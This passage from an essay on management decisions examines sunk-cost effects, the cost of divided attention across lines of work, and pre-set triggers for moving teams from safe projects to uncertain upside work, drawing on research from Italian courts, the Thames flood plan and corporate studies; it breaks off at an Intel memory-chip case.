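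People can also act differently from how they say they would. Białek and colleagues cite Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, who found a sunk-cost effect when participants answered hypothetical questions and the opposite effect when the same people performed a task. The evidence that effort creates a sunk-cost effect is also shaky. According to FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, a researcher tried and failed three times to reproduce an earlier finding that people stick with an option they have worked for.

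Heath (1995) found that people sometimes make the opposite error and stop too early because they set a mental budget and quit once they have used it up, even if the next step would be worthwhile. An organisation that has decided to spend at most 20 units on a project may abandon it at 20, although another 2 units would release 12.

Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes research finding that firms systematically fail to ignore sunk costs in losing ventures and are slow to sell those ventures, which distorts their investment considerably. This evidence from companies is more relevant than a student questionnaire, but it again concerns losing ventures.

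Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) tests whether people who can't decide about a change tend to stay where they are for too long. He invited people struggling with a decision, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship, to toss a coin online. For important decisions, those whose coin came up for change were much more likely to make the change than those whose coin came up against it, and they reported being happier six months later. Because the toss was random, this is better evidence than comparing people who changed with people who didn't.

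But Levitt's participants had volunteered for an experiment about changing their lives, so they may have been unusually ready for change. They also reported their own happiness, and people who had just left a job might want to believe they were right to. Since Levitt did not vary past spending, fear of the unknown could explain the result as well as sunk costs could. At most, his study suggests that managers who feel evenly divided about a move should check whether they have underestimated the yields of the new work. It doesn't suggest moving a team whose probability is far below break-even.

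### Reasons to attend to past costs

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is often rational to let sunk costs influence a decision, because they reveal information, affect reputation, and limit the money and time that remain. This doesn't contradict the rule to ignore sunk costs if each of these reasons concerns future results. The organisation can then estimate the size of each effect and include that in the calculation, instead of the past spending itself.

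Past spending most clearly matters to the decision when it leaves the organisation short of money. If all six spare teams move at once, the organisation needs a reserve of 30 units to survive the first year in the base case. If it has just spent that reserve on new equipment for its floor teams, it can safely move only four teams. The spending should affect the decision only because the money is gone, just as it would be if a fire had destroyed the reserve.

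Leaving a project that works can also damage an organisation's reputation. Partners who see it drop a good service after two years may hesitate to sign the next agreement. If this reduces the value of moving by 5 units per team in either scenario, the break-even probability for a now-or-never move rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The damage depends on what the organisation has promised and how it leaves, and hardly at all on what it has spent. The organisation could also harm its reputation by continuing work that had obviously stopped mattering.

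The philosopher Ryan Doody defends a more personal concern with reputation. In his account, which Economics Help quotes briefly, people have reason to hide shortcomings that would make them seem less desirable as teammates. Abandoning an expensive project can reveal that starting it was a mistake, so a manager may act rationally by continuing it at the organisation's expense. But this reason to continue is weak when the project has succeeded, because the manager can truthfully say that it was right for the base case and that the evidence has since changed.

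*Mnemonomics* argues that limited memory can justify considering sunk costs. People often forget why they began a project, but they can still see how much they put into it. Heavy spending suggests that they once had strong reasons, so a forgetful investor may sensibly be more willing to continue after spending more. In the paper's experiment, participants with normal memory were less eager to continue after high spending. When the researchers made it harder for them to remember, they were more eager to continue after high spending.

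An organisation whose founders have left may similarly not know why they funded a project. A small safe project that looks dispensable might be what lets the organisation keep an important licence, and the founders' spending could be the only visible sign of that. The organisation should then ask former staff or search the files, which is more informative than looking at the amount spent. For most safe projects, managers have years of records and don't need to guess. The founders also made their decision before the recent evidence for the upside scenario existed.

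Sunk costs can also motivate people. Someone who has paid for a year at a gym may go more often because she hates wasting money, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that this weakness can help people resist temptation. A team that expects managers to drop its project at the next exciting news may not do its best work. A habit of finishing projects therefore has some value, particularly for the four floor teams that keep the organisation open. It is less useful for a spare team whose members already want to move.

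IESE Business School uses the novelist John le Carré as an example of perseverance. His first two books sold modestly, but his editor kept buying his work, and the third became an international bestseller. If the editor was right to persist, it was because the next book was promising, not because of the money already spent on the first two. The example leaves out novelists whose third book sold no better.

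Thomas Kelly's defence is harder to restate as a future benefit. In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), he argues that a person can reasonably care whether earlier sacrifices were in vain, and that what she does now can sometimes determine whether they were. If people have died for a cause, its later success may give their deaths a meaning they would lack if it failed. A decision-maker who cares about this makes no logical error, because she values something that the economist's calculation leaves out.

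This could matter to a charity whose volunteers have spent years building a hospital, because their work will have helped nobody if the charity abandons it half-built. But a floor project that works has already produced results. The patients a clinic treated last year remain treated if the clinic closes, so its staff did not work in vain. Kelly's argument therefore gives an organisation a reason to finish a half-built project, but very little reason to keep running a successful one.

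### When the old project still works

Most research on escalation concerns failing projects. When an organisation is considering a pivot, its floor project is usually doing what it was meant to do, but something else may now be more valuable. Several of the usual explanations for escalation should be weaker in this case, because managers have no failure to justify and no loss to win back.

Arkes and Blumer explain much of the sunk-cost effect with *prospect theory*, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks when they are behind. Someone who has lost $10 million on a plane gambles on finishing it. But in the ten-team example, staying with the floor project is the safe choice and moving is the gamble. Prospect theory could therefore predict that managers who feel they have lost money on a floor project will move too early, while those who are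 pleased with it will stay too long.

One of Arkes and Blumer's experiments comes close to this situation. Students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered a press for $10,000 that was 50 percent faster than the company's current one and cost about half as much to run. The company could not sell its current press, but it had the $10,000. Of the students whose company had bought trucks, 77 percent would have bought the competitor's press, compared with 53 percent of those whose company had just bought a press. That new press worked perfectly well, and some students gave that as their reason for refusing. Arkes and Blumer found the same pattern after correcting for a difference in speed between the two offers.

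This suggests that people can hold on to a good purchase after something better appears. But the gap of 24 percentage points is much smaller than the 69-point gap in the aircraft story, and more than half of the students with a new press still bought the better one. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell found a similar minority among people who had worked to earn a lottery. When offered a better lottery in exchange, 23 percent kept the one they had. Some of them may have been attached to it simply because they owned it, regardless of the work they had put in.

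Conlon and Garland's first experiment included projects that were doing well. Half of the students read that a competitor's product was worse than their own, and they were much more willing to spend the next million than the other half were (77 percent compared with 54 percent). How close the project was to completion had about the same effect in both groups, and past spending had no significant effect in either. The wish to finish may therefore affect successful projects as much as failing ones. But the experiment didn't test whether people stay with a good project after a better option appears, because the students weren't shown a better use for the money.

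Managers can also err by leaving a working project for an upside scenario that never comes, a mistake that the usual escalation experiments do not test. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester find that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one too early. If a manager who once closed a good project too soon is reluctant to leave the current one, sunk costs may therefore have little to do with it.

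These causes are usually hard to separate in real cases. The top managers of Facit, a large and profitable Swedish company, regarded mechanical calculators as its key product and declined to produce electronic calculators that a subsidiary had designed. In the mid-1960s the company borrowed heavily to build new plants for mechanical calculators, and electronic ones later took over the market. The money spent on the plants may have made it harder to change course. But Facit's managers also believed that technology changed slowly, and that belief would have kept them making mechanical calculators even if the plants had cost nothing.

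To test directly how far sunk costs delay a pivot, researchers could give experienced managers a floor project with fixed yields and no end date, tell some that it had cost a little and others that it had cost a lot, and raise the probability of the upside scenario step by step until they moved a team. If the managers who believed the project had been expensive waited for a higher probability, the difference would measure the delay. It can't be estimated from the experiments by Arkes and Blumer, Staw, and Conlon and Garland, because in none of them were people asked to leave a working project for one whose value depended on an uncertain scenario.

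## The cost of divided attention

An organisation that has decided to leave its floor projects will often keep one small one going to avoid closing a service and disappointing the people who use it. Even if the project needs only one team out of ten, it also takes up the time of people outside that team. Directors still have to hire for it, deal with complaints and approve its accounts. The lawyer and the data specialist who serve the whole organisation have two sets of deadlines, and someone has to decide which comes first. The *distraction cost* is the output that other projects lose as a result.

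Suppose the directors meet once a month and spend one meeting on a staffing crisis at the last floor project. Two upside teams then have to wait another month for a decision they need. If those teams can do nothing useful in the meantime, the organisation loses 5 units in the upside scenario, and this loss won't appear in the floor project's budget. A floor team takes half a year to yield that much in the base case.

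### If a second line costs half a team

Suppose that running a second line of work, whatever its size, reduces the main line's output by half of what one team produces. As in the first version of the ten-team example, returns are constant and switching is free, so a floor team is worth 10 − 8*p* on average and an upside team 1 + 29*p*.

Nine teams are on upside work, and the managers wonder whether the tenth should stay on floor work. If it stays, the organisation gets one floor team's yield. It gives up what that team would have produced on upside work, plus half as much again through distraction. Keeping the floor team pays only if

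10 − 8*p* > 1.5 × (1 + 29*p*)

that is, when *p* is below 8.5/51.5, or 0.17. If all ten teams are on floor work instead, a first upside team pays only if

1 + 29*p* > 1.5 × (10 − 8*p*)

that is, when *p* is above 14/41, or 0.34. Distraction counts against a mixture whichever side the organisation starts from. It makes no difference to a choice between ten floor teams and ten upside teams, because neither has a second line, so that break-even probability stays at 0.24.

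| Distraction cost, in teams | Last floor team worth keeping below | First upside team pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

When *p* is between the two thresholds, managers who consider one team at a time can miss a gain from moving them all. At *p* = 0.3, moving one of ten floor teams loses 1.7 units on average, so they will keep deciding against it, although moving all ten would gain 21. Moving several teams together lowers the break-even probability, to 0.29 for two teams and 0.26 for six, because it spreads the loss from distraction over more gains.

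An organisation that needs four floor teams to stay open must run two lines once it does any upside work. For its six spare teams, the relevant figure is 0.26, so distraction hardly affects whether they should move, but it may affect whether the organisation meets its floor. With four floor and six upside teams, the organisation produces 46 units in the base case. If the distraction falls on the floor teams instead of the upside teams, output falls by 5 units to 41, only one more than the organisation needs.

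These results assume constant returns. If returns diminish, the first team on a new line of work may gain enough to outweigh the loss from divided attention, so splitting resources can still be best.

### Juggling

*Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2012) explains why dividing attention causes delay even when nobody forgets anything or gets tired. Suppose a worker has two projects that each need ten days of work. If she alternates between them daily, she finishes one on day 19 and the other on day 20, an average of 19.5 days. If she completes one before starting the other, she finishes the first on day 10, nine days sooner, and the second still on day 20, an average of 15 days.

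Their full model, which the American Economic Review published in 2014, describes a worker who always has more projects than she can finish and divides her effort equally among all those she has opened. Let *c* be the most projects she could finish in a year, *ν* the number she opens and *ω* the number she actually finishes. Then *ω* is the smaller solution of

*ω*/*c* − log *ω* = *ν*/*c* − log *ν*

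where log is the natural logarithm. For a worker who could finish ten projects a year, the formula gives:

| Projects opened per year | Projects finished per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4.1 |

She works equally hard in every row of the table. The missing output is work tied up in a growing number of half-finished projects. Few people divide their time so evenly, though a lawyer or finance director who serves every project may come close. In most offices the loss would be smaller than the table shows.

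In an extended version of the model, clients or co-workers make the worker juggle by lobbying her to start their projects ahead of the others, and some lobbying always happens in equilibrium. In an organisation with two lines of work, the head of each will press the same specialists for an early start. Juggling also lowers the return on the worker's effort, so she has less reason to work hard.

Urgent problems in a running service can also crowd out newer work. Coviello and colleagues cite research on "firefighting", in which managers move people to fix unexpected flaws in nearly finished projects. This leaves earlier-stage projects short-staffed, and they then develop flaws of their own. An upside project is usually the newer one, so it is likely to lose people.

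### Judges in Milan and Rome

In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) found that among Italian judges with the same workload, those who kept more trials open at once took longer to complete their cases. Those judges might also have been slower for other reasons, so the researchers used differences in case difficulty to isolate the effect of juggling trials. *Multitasking, Multi-Armed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (Bray, Coviello and colleagues, 2016) reports their estimate that 1 percent more juggling makes cases last 2 percent longer.

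Some Italian lawyers and judges replied that judges couldn't work on fewer cases at once. Bray and colleagues responded with a field experiment at Rome's labour court of appeal. Judges there normally scheduled one hearing at a time, and each new hearing went to the end of the queue, so a judge returned to a case after about nine months, having seen some 500 others. From January 2011, six judges instead estimated how many hearings a new case would need, usually between two and four, and booked them all at the start, at least six weeks apart. Another 44 judges kept the usual system.

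The six judges' cases became 111 days (12 percent) shorter than they would have been if the judges had followed their colleagues' trend. The whole court was getting slower at the time, but the average wait for a hearing rose by 23 days for the six judges, compared with 71 days for the others. The rate of appeals to Italy's supreme court against the six judges' rulings also fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the others, or by 1.5 to 2.5 points in the more cautious estimates. The six judges thought they forgot less between hearings and ruled more fairly.

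The researchers did not choose the six judges at random. The president of their section had heard about the Milan results, asked to try the method and persuaded her five colleagues to join. To test whether chance could explain the results, the researchers randomly relabelled judges as "treated" 10,000 times. In the simplest version of the analysis, only one relabelling gave stronger results on all three measures (the share of hearings that closed a case, the waiting time and the appeals). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but judges keen to improve may have changed other habits too.

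A judge with hundreds of similar cases also differs from a board with two lines of work. The experiment is good evidence that long gaps between periods of attention slow people down, but weak evidence for any particular estimate of the capacity lost to distraction, such as half a team.

Finishing one case before starting another suited this court because cases became more likely to end with each hearing. The first hearing ended a case 29 percent of the time, the second 37 percent and the third 45 percent. But Bray and colleagues show that rotating between projects is better if the chance of finishing falls with each attempt and people forget nothing. The chance falls in some research, because each failed attempt suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. So a director may be right to give several research ideas a short trial each, while seeing a building project through to the end.

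### After a company diversifies

Evidence on whole companies is closer to the organisation's decision. Schoar (2002), in *Effects of Corporate Diversification on Productivity*, used American census data to follow manufacturing plants as their owners moved into new industries. The plants a company acquired became more productive, but those it already owned became less productive, and the company's overall productivity fell. She attributes the fall to managers concentrating on the new business at the expense of the old.

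This suggests that existing floor teams may suffer when an organisation starts its first upside project. It is weaker evidence about the other threshold, where a small old project takes attention from a large new one. In Schoar's data the old plants suffered, so a leftover floor project may be neglected rather than distract anyone. That could be worse if the organisation kept the project to secure the floor.

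Schoar also found that conglomerates, companies active in several industries, were *more* productive than single-industry firms at any given time. But *Industrial De-Diversification and its Consequences for Productivity*, which also used census data on plants, found that among companies with the same number of plants, those in more industries had less productive plants. Comparisons between companies can mislead in either direction, because well-run firms may be the ones able to diversify. Following the same plants over time avoids part of this problem, so Schoar's result about change is more useful here.

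The relation Schoar found between diversification and productivity doesn't prove that diversifying distracts companies. They may choose to diversify just when their old business has run out of good opportunities, and Gomes and Livdan's model of firms' decisions to diversify reproduces the same relation. Schoar's data also concern acquisitions, which bring new people, computer systems and owners. An organisation that moves one of its own teams avoids most of that upheaval.

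### Attention left on the previous task

People may also keep thinking about one task after they start the next, which Leroy (2009) calls attention residue. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments on it, and *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how they worked. In the first, 84 undergraduates did a word puzzle and then assessed job candidates' CVs. Some had a puzzle they could finish, and others had an impossible one. To create time pressure, half were told that other people had struggled to finish in the five minutes available. Between the two tasks, the students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Anyone unusually quick to recognise words from the puzzle was probably still thinking about it.

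Students who finished the puzzle under time pressure showed less attention residue than the rest. In the second experiment, with 78 students, those who finished under pressure also did better at assessing the CVs. Finishing without time pressure did not help in the same way. Leroy thinks a tight deadline lets people feel that a task is really over.

Managers never get that feeling from a floor project that their organisation keeps running indefinitely. But a five-minute puzzle is very different from running two services for years, so the experiments can't show how much an organisation loses to distraction. They do support a simple precaution. An article from the University of Washington describes Leroy and Glomb's "ready-to-resume" plan, in which people take about a minute before switching tasks to note where they stopped and what they should do next.

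Management advice often gives round figures for the time lost to switching, such as 20 percent of working time for each extra project or 40 percent for switching in general, usually without naming a study that measured them. Such a figure is usable in the break-even formula only if the manager can find out who measured it, for what kind of work and compared with what.

Even figures with a known origin may measure something other than the cost of divided attention. Coviello and colleagues cite a study by Gonzalez and Mark (2005), in which information workers dealt with about 12 different areas of work a day and spent an average of 10.5 minutes on one before switching. These figures show how fragmented the work was, but not how much the workers would have produced without the interruptions. Some of those interruptions were other people's urgent work.

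### Why a narrow strategy can motivate staff

A second line of business can reduce output even if nobody is interrupted. *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1994) models a firm that depends on its employees for new ideas. The firm can't easily reward the effort behind an idea, so employees gain only when the firm uses it. A firm with several lines of business will sometimes pass over a good idea in one line because it has a better one in another. Employees who foresee this put less effort into finding ideas. A firm that commits to a narrow range of activities gives up some profitable opportunities but gets more effort from its employees.

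Suppose an employee can make an effort that costs her the equivalent of €2,000 and produces a usable idea half the time. She gets a €5,000 bonus if the organisation adopts the idea. If the organisation has one line, her expected bonus is €2,500, so she makes the effort. Now suppose it has a second line with an employee like her, but can adopt only one idea a year and is equally likely to prefer either. If both employees try, each has a 37.5 percent chance of a bonus, so her expected bonus falls to €1,875. That is less than the effort costs, so at least one of them will stop trying. The organisation could offer larger bonuses, but they would make every idea more expensive to adopt.

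Staff on a leftover safe project are in a particularly weak position, because they know the organisation's next investment will almost certainly go to upside work. But the case for a narrow strategy can also delay a pivot that should happen. A narrow strategy motivates people only if they believe the organisation will stick to it, and moving to upside work breaks that commitment. It also adds less effort in teams that follow established routines and need few new ideas, as many teams on safe projects do.

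People can favor focus more strongly than the evidence supports. *Concentration of Force*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, urges groups to concentrate their efforts at decisive moments, but it relies on military analogies and anecdotes and doesn't measure what a divided group loses.

### When a second line costs little

The cost of distraction depends on what the floor project and the upside teams share. If the floor project has its own director, accounts and specialists, the two no longer compete for them, but this separate support costs money. Suppose it costs 2 units a year for a first upside team and removes the distraction entirely. The team is then worth funding when 37*p* − 9 is above 2, so the threshold is 0.30 instead of 0.34. Separation is harder at the top, because the same board still decides how to divide the money.

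Teams with spare capacity can take on a second line of work with almost no loss to the first. If ten floor teams each spend 5 percent of the year waiting for permits or deliveries, they have half a team's time to spare between them. Bray and colleagues cite two studies that found this advantage in having several projects and recommend a modest amount of multitasking. The Roman judges also worked on several cases at once. Lawyers needed at least six weeks to prepare for the next hearing, so each judge kept about six weeks' worth of cases open and never sat idle waiting for one.

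Variety may even raise output. Bray and colleagues also cite studies in which waiters were more focused when they had more tables and bankers were more productive when their work varied from day to day. They caution that workload, rather than variety, might explain both results.

Organisations also differ in how well they cope with divided attention. In a theoretical model of firms with several products, Nocke and Yeaple (2010) assume that adding products raises the cost of making each one, but raises it less in more capable organisations. This is plausible, though managers can easily overestimate how capable their own organisation is.

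A pilot is easier to justify despite the distraction it causes, because it produces information as well as output. In the earlier example, a one-team pilot lost 21 units in the base case and gained 328 in the upside scenario. If distraction takes up half a floor team's work, the base-case loss rises to 26. In the upside scenario, distraction removes 1 unit in the first year. Upside work then becomes the main activity, and the distraction of keeping four floor teams reduces its output by 15 units in each of the next two years, so the gain falls to 297. The pilot's break-even probability rises only from 0.06 to 0.08. Distraction is therefore a much better reason to close a small project that teaches the organisation nothing new than to refuse a pilot.

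### Measuring the cost

An organisation can get a rough idea of how divided its attention is from its directors' calendars. If one floor team out of ten takes up a quarter of their meetings for a month, it probably uses more of the organisation's resources than its budget suggests. The organisation can also record how long upside teams wait for decisions and how many projects each shared specialist has open. These figures can help it decide where to look for lost output, though they don't measure the loss.

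An organisation can estimate the loss from divided attention with a comparison like the one in the Roman experiment. It needs some teams that share managers or specialists with the second line, some that don't, and records of what both groups produced before and after the second line began. Suppose a pilot shares its director and support staff with five floor teams, while five others have their own. Over the next year, average output falls from 10 units to 9.2 in the first group and from 10 to 9.8 in the second. The second group's drop of 0.2 units reflects whatever lowered output everywhere, so distraction accounts for the other 0.6 units lost per team in the first group. Across five teams, that is 3 units, or 0.3 of a floor team. With this figure in place of one half, a first upside team is worthwhile when the upside's probability is above 0.30, and a last floor team is worth keeping when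 it is below 0.19.

With so few teams, a gap like this could easily be luck. The organisation can run the same kind of check as the researchers in Rome. There are only 252 ways to choose five teams out of ten, so a spreadsheet can calculate the gap for each one. If dozens of the other groupings show a gap at least as large, the organisation has learned little about distraction.

The estimate will be too low if the second group of teams also lost some of the board's attention. It will be too high if the organisation gave the pilot to teams that were already struggling. Managers should also check whether the gap closes after the first few months. If it does, most of the gap came from starting something new, which belongs in the switching cost and won't recur every year.

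## Setting triggers, choosing who decides, and winding down

In the three-year example where teams can return, the six spare teams should move once the probability of the upside scenario exceeds 0.43. Managers can agree on that figure and still do nothing, because they can't observe the probability directly. They see evidence such as a customer's letter or a competitor's announcement, and then argue about what it means. A *trigger* settles most of that argument beforehand. It specifies an observable indicator, the level that prompts action, the date of the check, the person who makes it, and the action that follows.

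### A complete trigger

The ten-team organisation starts with a 10 percent probability. Its managers pick four large customers in unconnected industries, so that a single subsidy or consultant's report is unlikely to influence them all. As before, each customer has a 60 percent chance of asking for upside work in the upside scenario and a 20 percent chance in the base case. A request therefore triples the odds of the upside scenario, and silence halves them. The earlier thresholds (0.06 for a pilot and 0.43 for moving all six teams) then give an action for every possible count:

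| Customers that ask by 31 March | Probability of the upside scenario | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | None |
| 1 | 4% | None |
| 2 | 20% | One-team pilot |
| 3 | 60% | Move six teams |
| 4 | 90% | Move six teams |

The trigger for moving all six teams, and the one for bringing them back, could read as follows:

| | Move to upside work | Return to floor work |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Written requests from the four customers | Paid contracts with the customers that asked |
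| Level | Three or more | None |
| Date | 31 March | 31 March of the following year |
| Owner | Finance director | Finance director |
| Action | Six spare teams start moving within a month | All six start returning within a month |

The finance director does the counting because she runs neither kind of project. The action goes ahead unless the board records a reason it could not have known when it set the trigger. The trigger should also state that only four teams move if the organisation no longer has its reserve of 30 units.

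The return trigger uses contracts because a customer can make a request with almost no commitment. Suppose each customer that makes a request has an 80 percent chance of signing within a year in the upside scenario and a 10 percent chance in the base case. If three customers make requests and none signs, the probability of the upside scenario falls from 60 percent to about 2 percent. With two years left, returning gains 12 units per team in the base case and loses 62 in the upside scenario, so the teams should return if that probability is below 12/74, or about 16 percent. If only one customer signs, the probability is 37 percent and the teams stay, although 37 percent would not have been enough to justify moving all six originally.

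Managers should also work out how often a trigger will be wrong. In the base case, there is only a 3 percent chance that three or more customers ask, so false alarms are rare. But in the upside scenario that chance is still only 48 percent. There is a 35 percent chance that exactly two ask, which starts the pilot, and an 18 percent chance that fewer than two ask and the organisation does nothing. It should therefore repeat the check each year with a new estimate.

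### Acting before the level is reached

Some actions take so long that an organisation has to decide well before it needs the result. London's flood defences are an extreme example. According to the German development agency GIZ (2024), engineers designed the Thames Barrier for a useful life of 60 years, using early-1970s assumptions about climate change. A major change to the defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, so planners who waited until the barrier was too low would be decades late.

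A graph in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows how planners on the Thames set the date for a decision. They forecast when an indicator such as sea level will reach the value at which they need new defences, then subtract the time it takes to plan and build them. Suppose that value is 40 centimetres above today's level and the work takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it reaches that level in 80 years, so the decision is due in 50. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, the decision is due in 10 years. Planners who allow for the uncertainty set an earlier date than the best estimate gives.

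The same reasoning affects which indicator an organisation chooses. If the ten-team organisation needs nine months to hire specialists and wants its upside teams ready when customers sign their first contracts, it can't use those contracts as its trigger. It has to act on the requests, which come earlier but are weaker evidence.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a general method for planning a sequence of such decisions. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes its main parts. Each action works only until conditions reach an *adaptation tipping point*, where it stops meeting the objective. There can also be *opportunity tipping points*. Planners draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with actions as lines and the points where one action can replace another as stations. They then choose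 what to do first, which later options to keep open, and which signals to use to decide when to switch actions.

The ten-team organisation's map would begin with all ten teams on floor work. The pilot would start when the probability reaches 0.06, and all six spare teams would leave floor work at 0.43. The last four would leave at a higher probability, which depends on how bad the organisation judges ruin to be. Drawing the map helps managers notice present decisions that would rule out a later move. A ten-year lease on a floor team's building, for example, might save a little rent but prevent that team from moving at 0.43. The map also needs routes back to floor work, because the probability can fall, whereas the sea level is unlikely to.

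The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, launched in 2012, uses this approach and contains alternative routes for more than four metres of sea-level rise. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), which summarises the first five-year review, reports on ten indicators, including sea level, the number of people and buildings at risk, and the condition of the defences. The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The plan has not yet faced its hardest test, which is whether a government will pay for a new barrier when the decision falls due.

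### Do stopping rules and new decision-makers work?

None of the studies below tests a move away from a project that still works. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to stop a failing new product and tested five aids meant to help them stop. Giving them better information did little, as did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch. The two most effective aids were giving executives a ready-made stopping rule and having a new person decide whether to stop, with the new person slightly more effective. No aid completely removed the bias toward continuing.

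The result for self-set rules is less favourable than an earlier one. Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several methods and found that setting minimum targets in advance was among the three most effective. The other two were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker and judging people by how they decided instead of by the result. This last method now looks doubtful, because two later experiments with closely matched materials found no effect from holding people accountable for either their decision process or the result. An organisation can avoid relying on the conflicting evidence about self-set rules by having the board, not the head of the project, set the minimum target.

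A stopping rule can even make people persist. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) asked 128 MBA students whether to continue a valve maker's new product, whose market share had slipped to 23.75 percent. Some had read that the share must be at least 25 percent, which meant they should stop, and the others had no such rule. Of the students with the rule, 73 percent continued, compared with 51 percent of those without it. The students with the rule also thought the results were less bad and the goal was easier to reach. Liang suggests that the rule gave them a nearby target, when the product's real target was much higher.

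New decision-makers were affected most. Among students who had not launched the product, 69 percent continued when there was a rule and 35 percent when there was none. A second experiment, with a market share of 9.5 percent and a minimum of 10 percent, gave a similar pattern, though the overall difference was only marginally significant. The ten-team organisation would face the same temptation on the return date if no customer had signed but one was "about to". This is a good reason to make the action the default and require written grounds for an exception.

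Evidence from working organisations is scarcer. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks set aside more money for expected loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict departures, so the more likely explanation is that new managers were more willing to admit the problem. But new managers also benefit from declaring losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors, and some of the loans they wrote off might have recovered.

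Dunegan tested having different people make the first and later decisions in a functioning organisation and found only conditional support for it. The 2022 replication of Staw's experiment, which also concerned a change of responsibility, had mixed results. A new decision-maker probably helps in some situations, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The original decision-maker may be the better choice when the first decision was presented as a *real option*, an investment that the company could later expand or abandon depending on events. In Boulding, Guha and Staelin's *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2017), people who had taken part in a decision presented this way treated bad news as more serious and more important, and escalated less. This suggests different arrangements for the two triggers. Somebody without a history in the floor projects should decide whether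 teams leave them, since nobody planned an exit when those projects began. The people who approve the pilot or the move can also decide on the return, if they discussed the return trigger when they gave approval.

A newcomer can make the opposite mistake and move teams just to make an impression. The head of the upside projects has a similar interest in moving them. Both should present evidence to the board, but neither should have the deciding vote.

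### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Writing a trigger forces managers to state what they expect and what would change their minds. Camuffo and colleagues tested a broader version of this habit on 116 founders in Milan, in a trial published in 2020. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms.

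In each trial, the researchers randomly divided the firms into two groups that attended the same number of training sessions and learned the same tools, such as interviews, surveys and a one-page summary of a business model. Only the treated group learned to write down why the business should work, derive predictions from that theory, test them, and revise their beliefs. One London founder believed that electronics customers cared about solving a problem rather than technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. Those cards sold much better than the others, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

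Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. The training made firms 9.8 percentage points more likely to end their project. Treated firms were also more likely to make one or two radical changes, meaning major changes in what they offered or to whom, and less likely to make none or more than two. Most firms in both groups made no radical changes.

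The finding about ending projects is firmer than the one about changing them. The 2020 trial reported more radical changes among treated founders. An earlier version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer, and the published version reports a middle number. Ending a project is an improvement only if it should have ended, and nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned. Treated firms' revenue grew faster on average, but many firms had no revenue. The trials support teaching managers to test their assumptions, but they don't isolate the effect of setting a trigger in advance.

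### Stale triggers and gamed ones

A trigger level that was right when the board set it can become wrong before it is reached. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*, for example, reports that upgrades will take significantly longer than expected and that some defences need raising earlier. In the earlier illustration, with the sea rising by 10 millimetres a year, an increase in building time from 30 to 40 years would make the decision due immediately instead of in ten years.

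The usual remedy for an outdated trigger is to review it on fixed dates. The Environment Agency can also switch to another route if projections rise significantly (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). But managers may call a trigger outdated because they dislike what it requires. To prevent this, the ten-team organisation could revise its trigger every October, six months before the count, and otherwise leave it alone. An exception is reasonable if the indicator stops working, for instance because one of the four customers goes bankrupt.

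Gaming is harder to prevent. McNamara (2002) studied bank lending, where a worse rating for a borrower could bring closer monitoring or a new decision-maker. Both measures could reduce escalation, but they depended on loan officers acknowledging that a borrower had deteriorated, and the prospect of these measures made officers reluctant to do so.

In the ten-team example, a sales manager who wants the upside projects could ask friendly customers to send a letter. If this raises the chance of a request in the base case from 20 to 40 percent, three requests imply a 20 percent probability of the upside scenario instead of 60 percent. That would justify a pilot but not moving six teams. The organisation could ask for a deposit with each request, which customers will not pay as a favour, or have the finance director telephone the customers. If neither is possible, the trigger should start a review,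 with a deadline for the board's decision, instead of a move.

These precautions leave some room for manipulation, but so does deciding without a trigger. A manager who can produce three misleading letters can also produce a misleading presentation, and without a written trigger level the board is less likely to notice that the standard has changed.

### How Intel left memory chips

Intel stopped making its founding product, DRAM (dynamic random access memory) chips, partly because of a rule that nobody had designed for that purpose. These chips hold the data a computer is using. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) calls Intel the first successful mover in the field. *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991) says the company thought of itself as "the DRAM company". Commoncog, a site about business, quotes an insider's recollection that even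 ten years into the business, "Intel still stood for memories".

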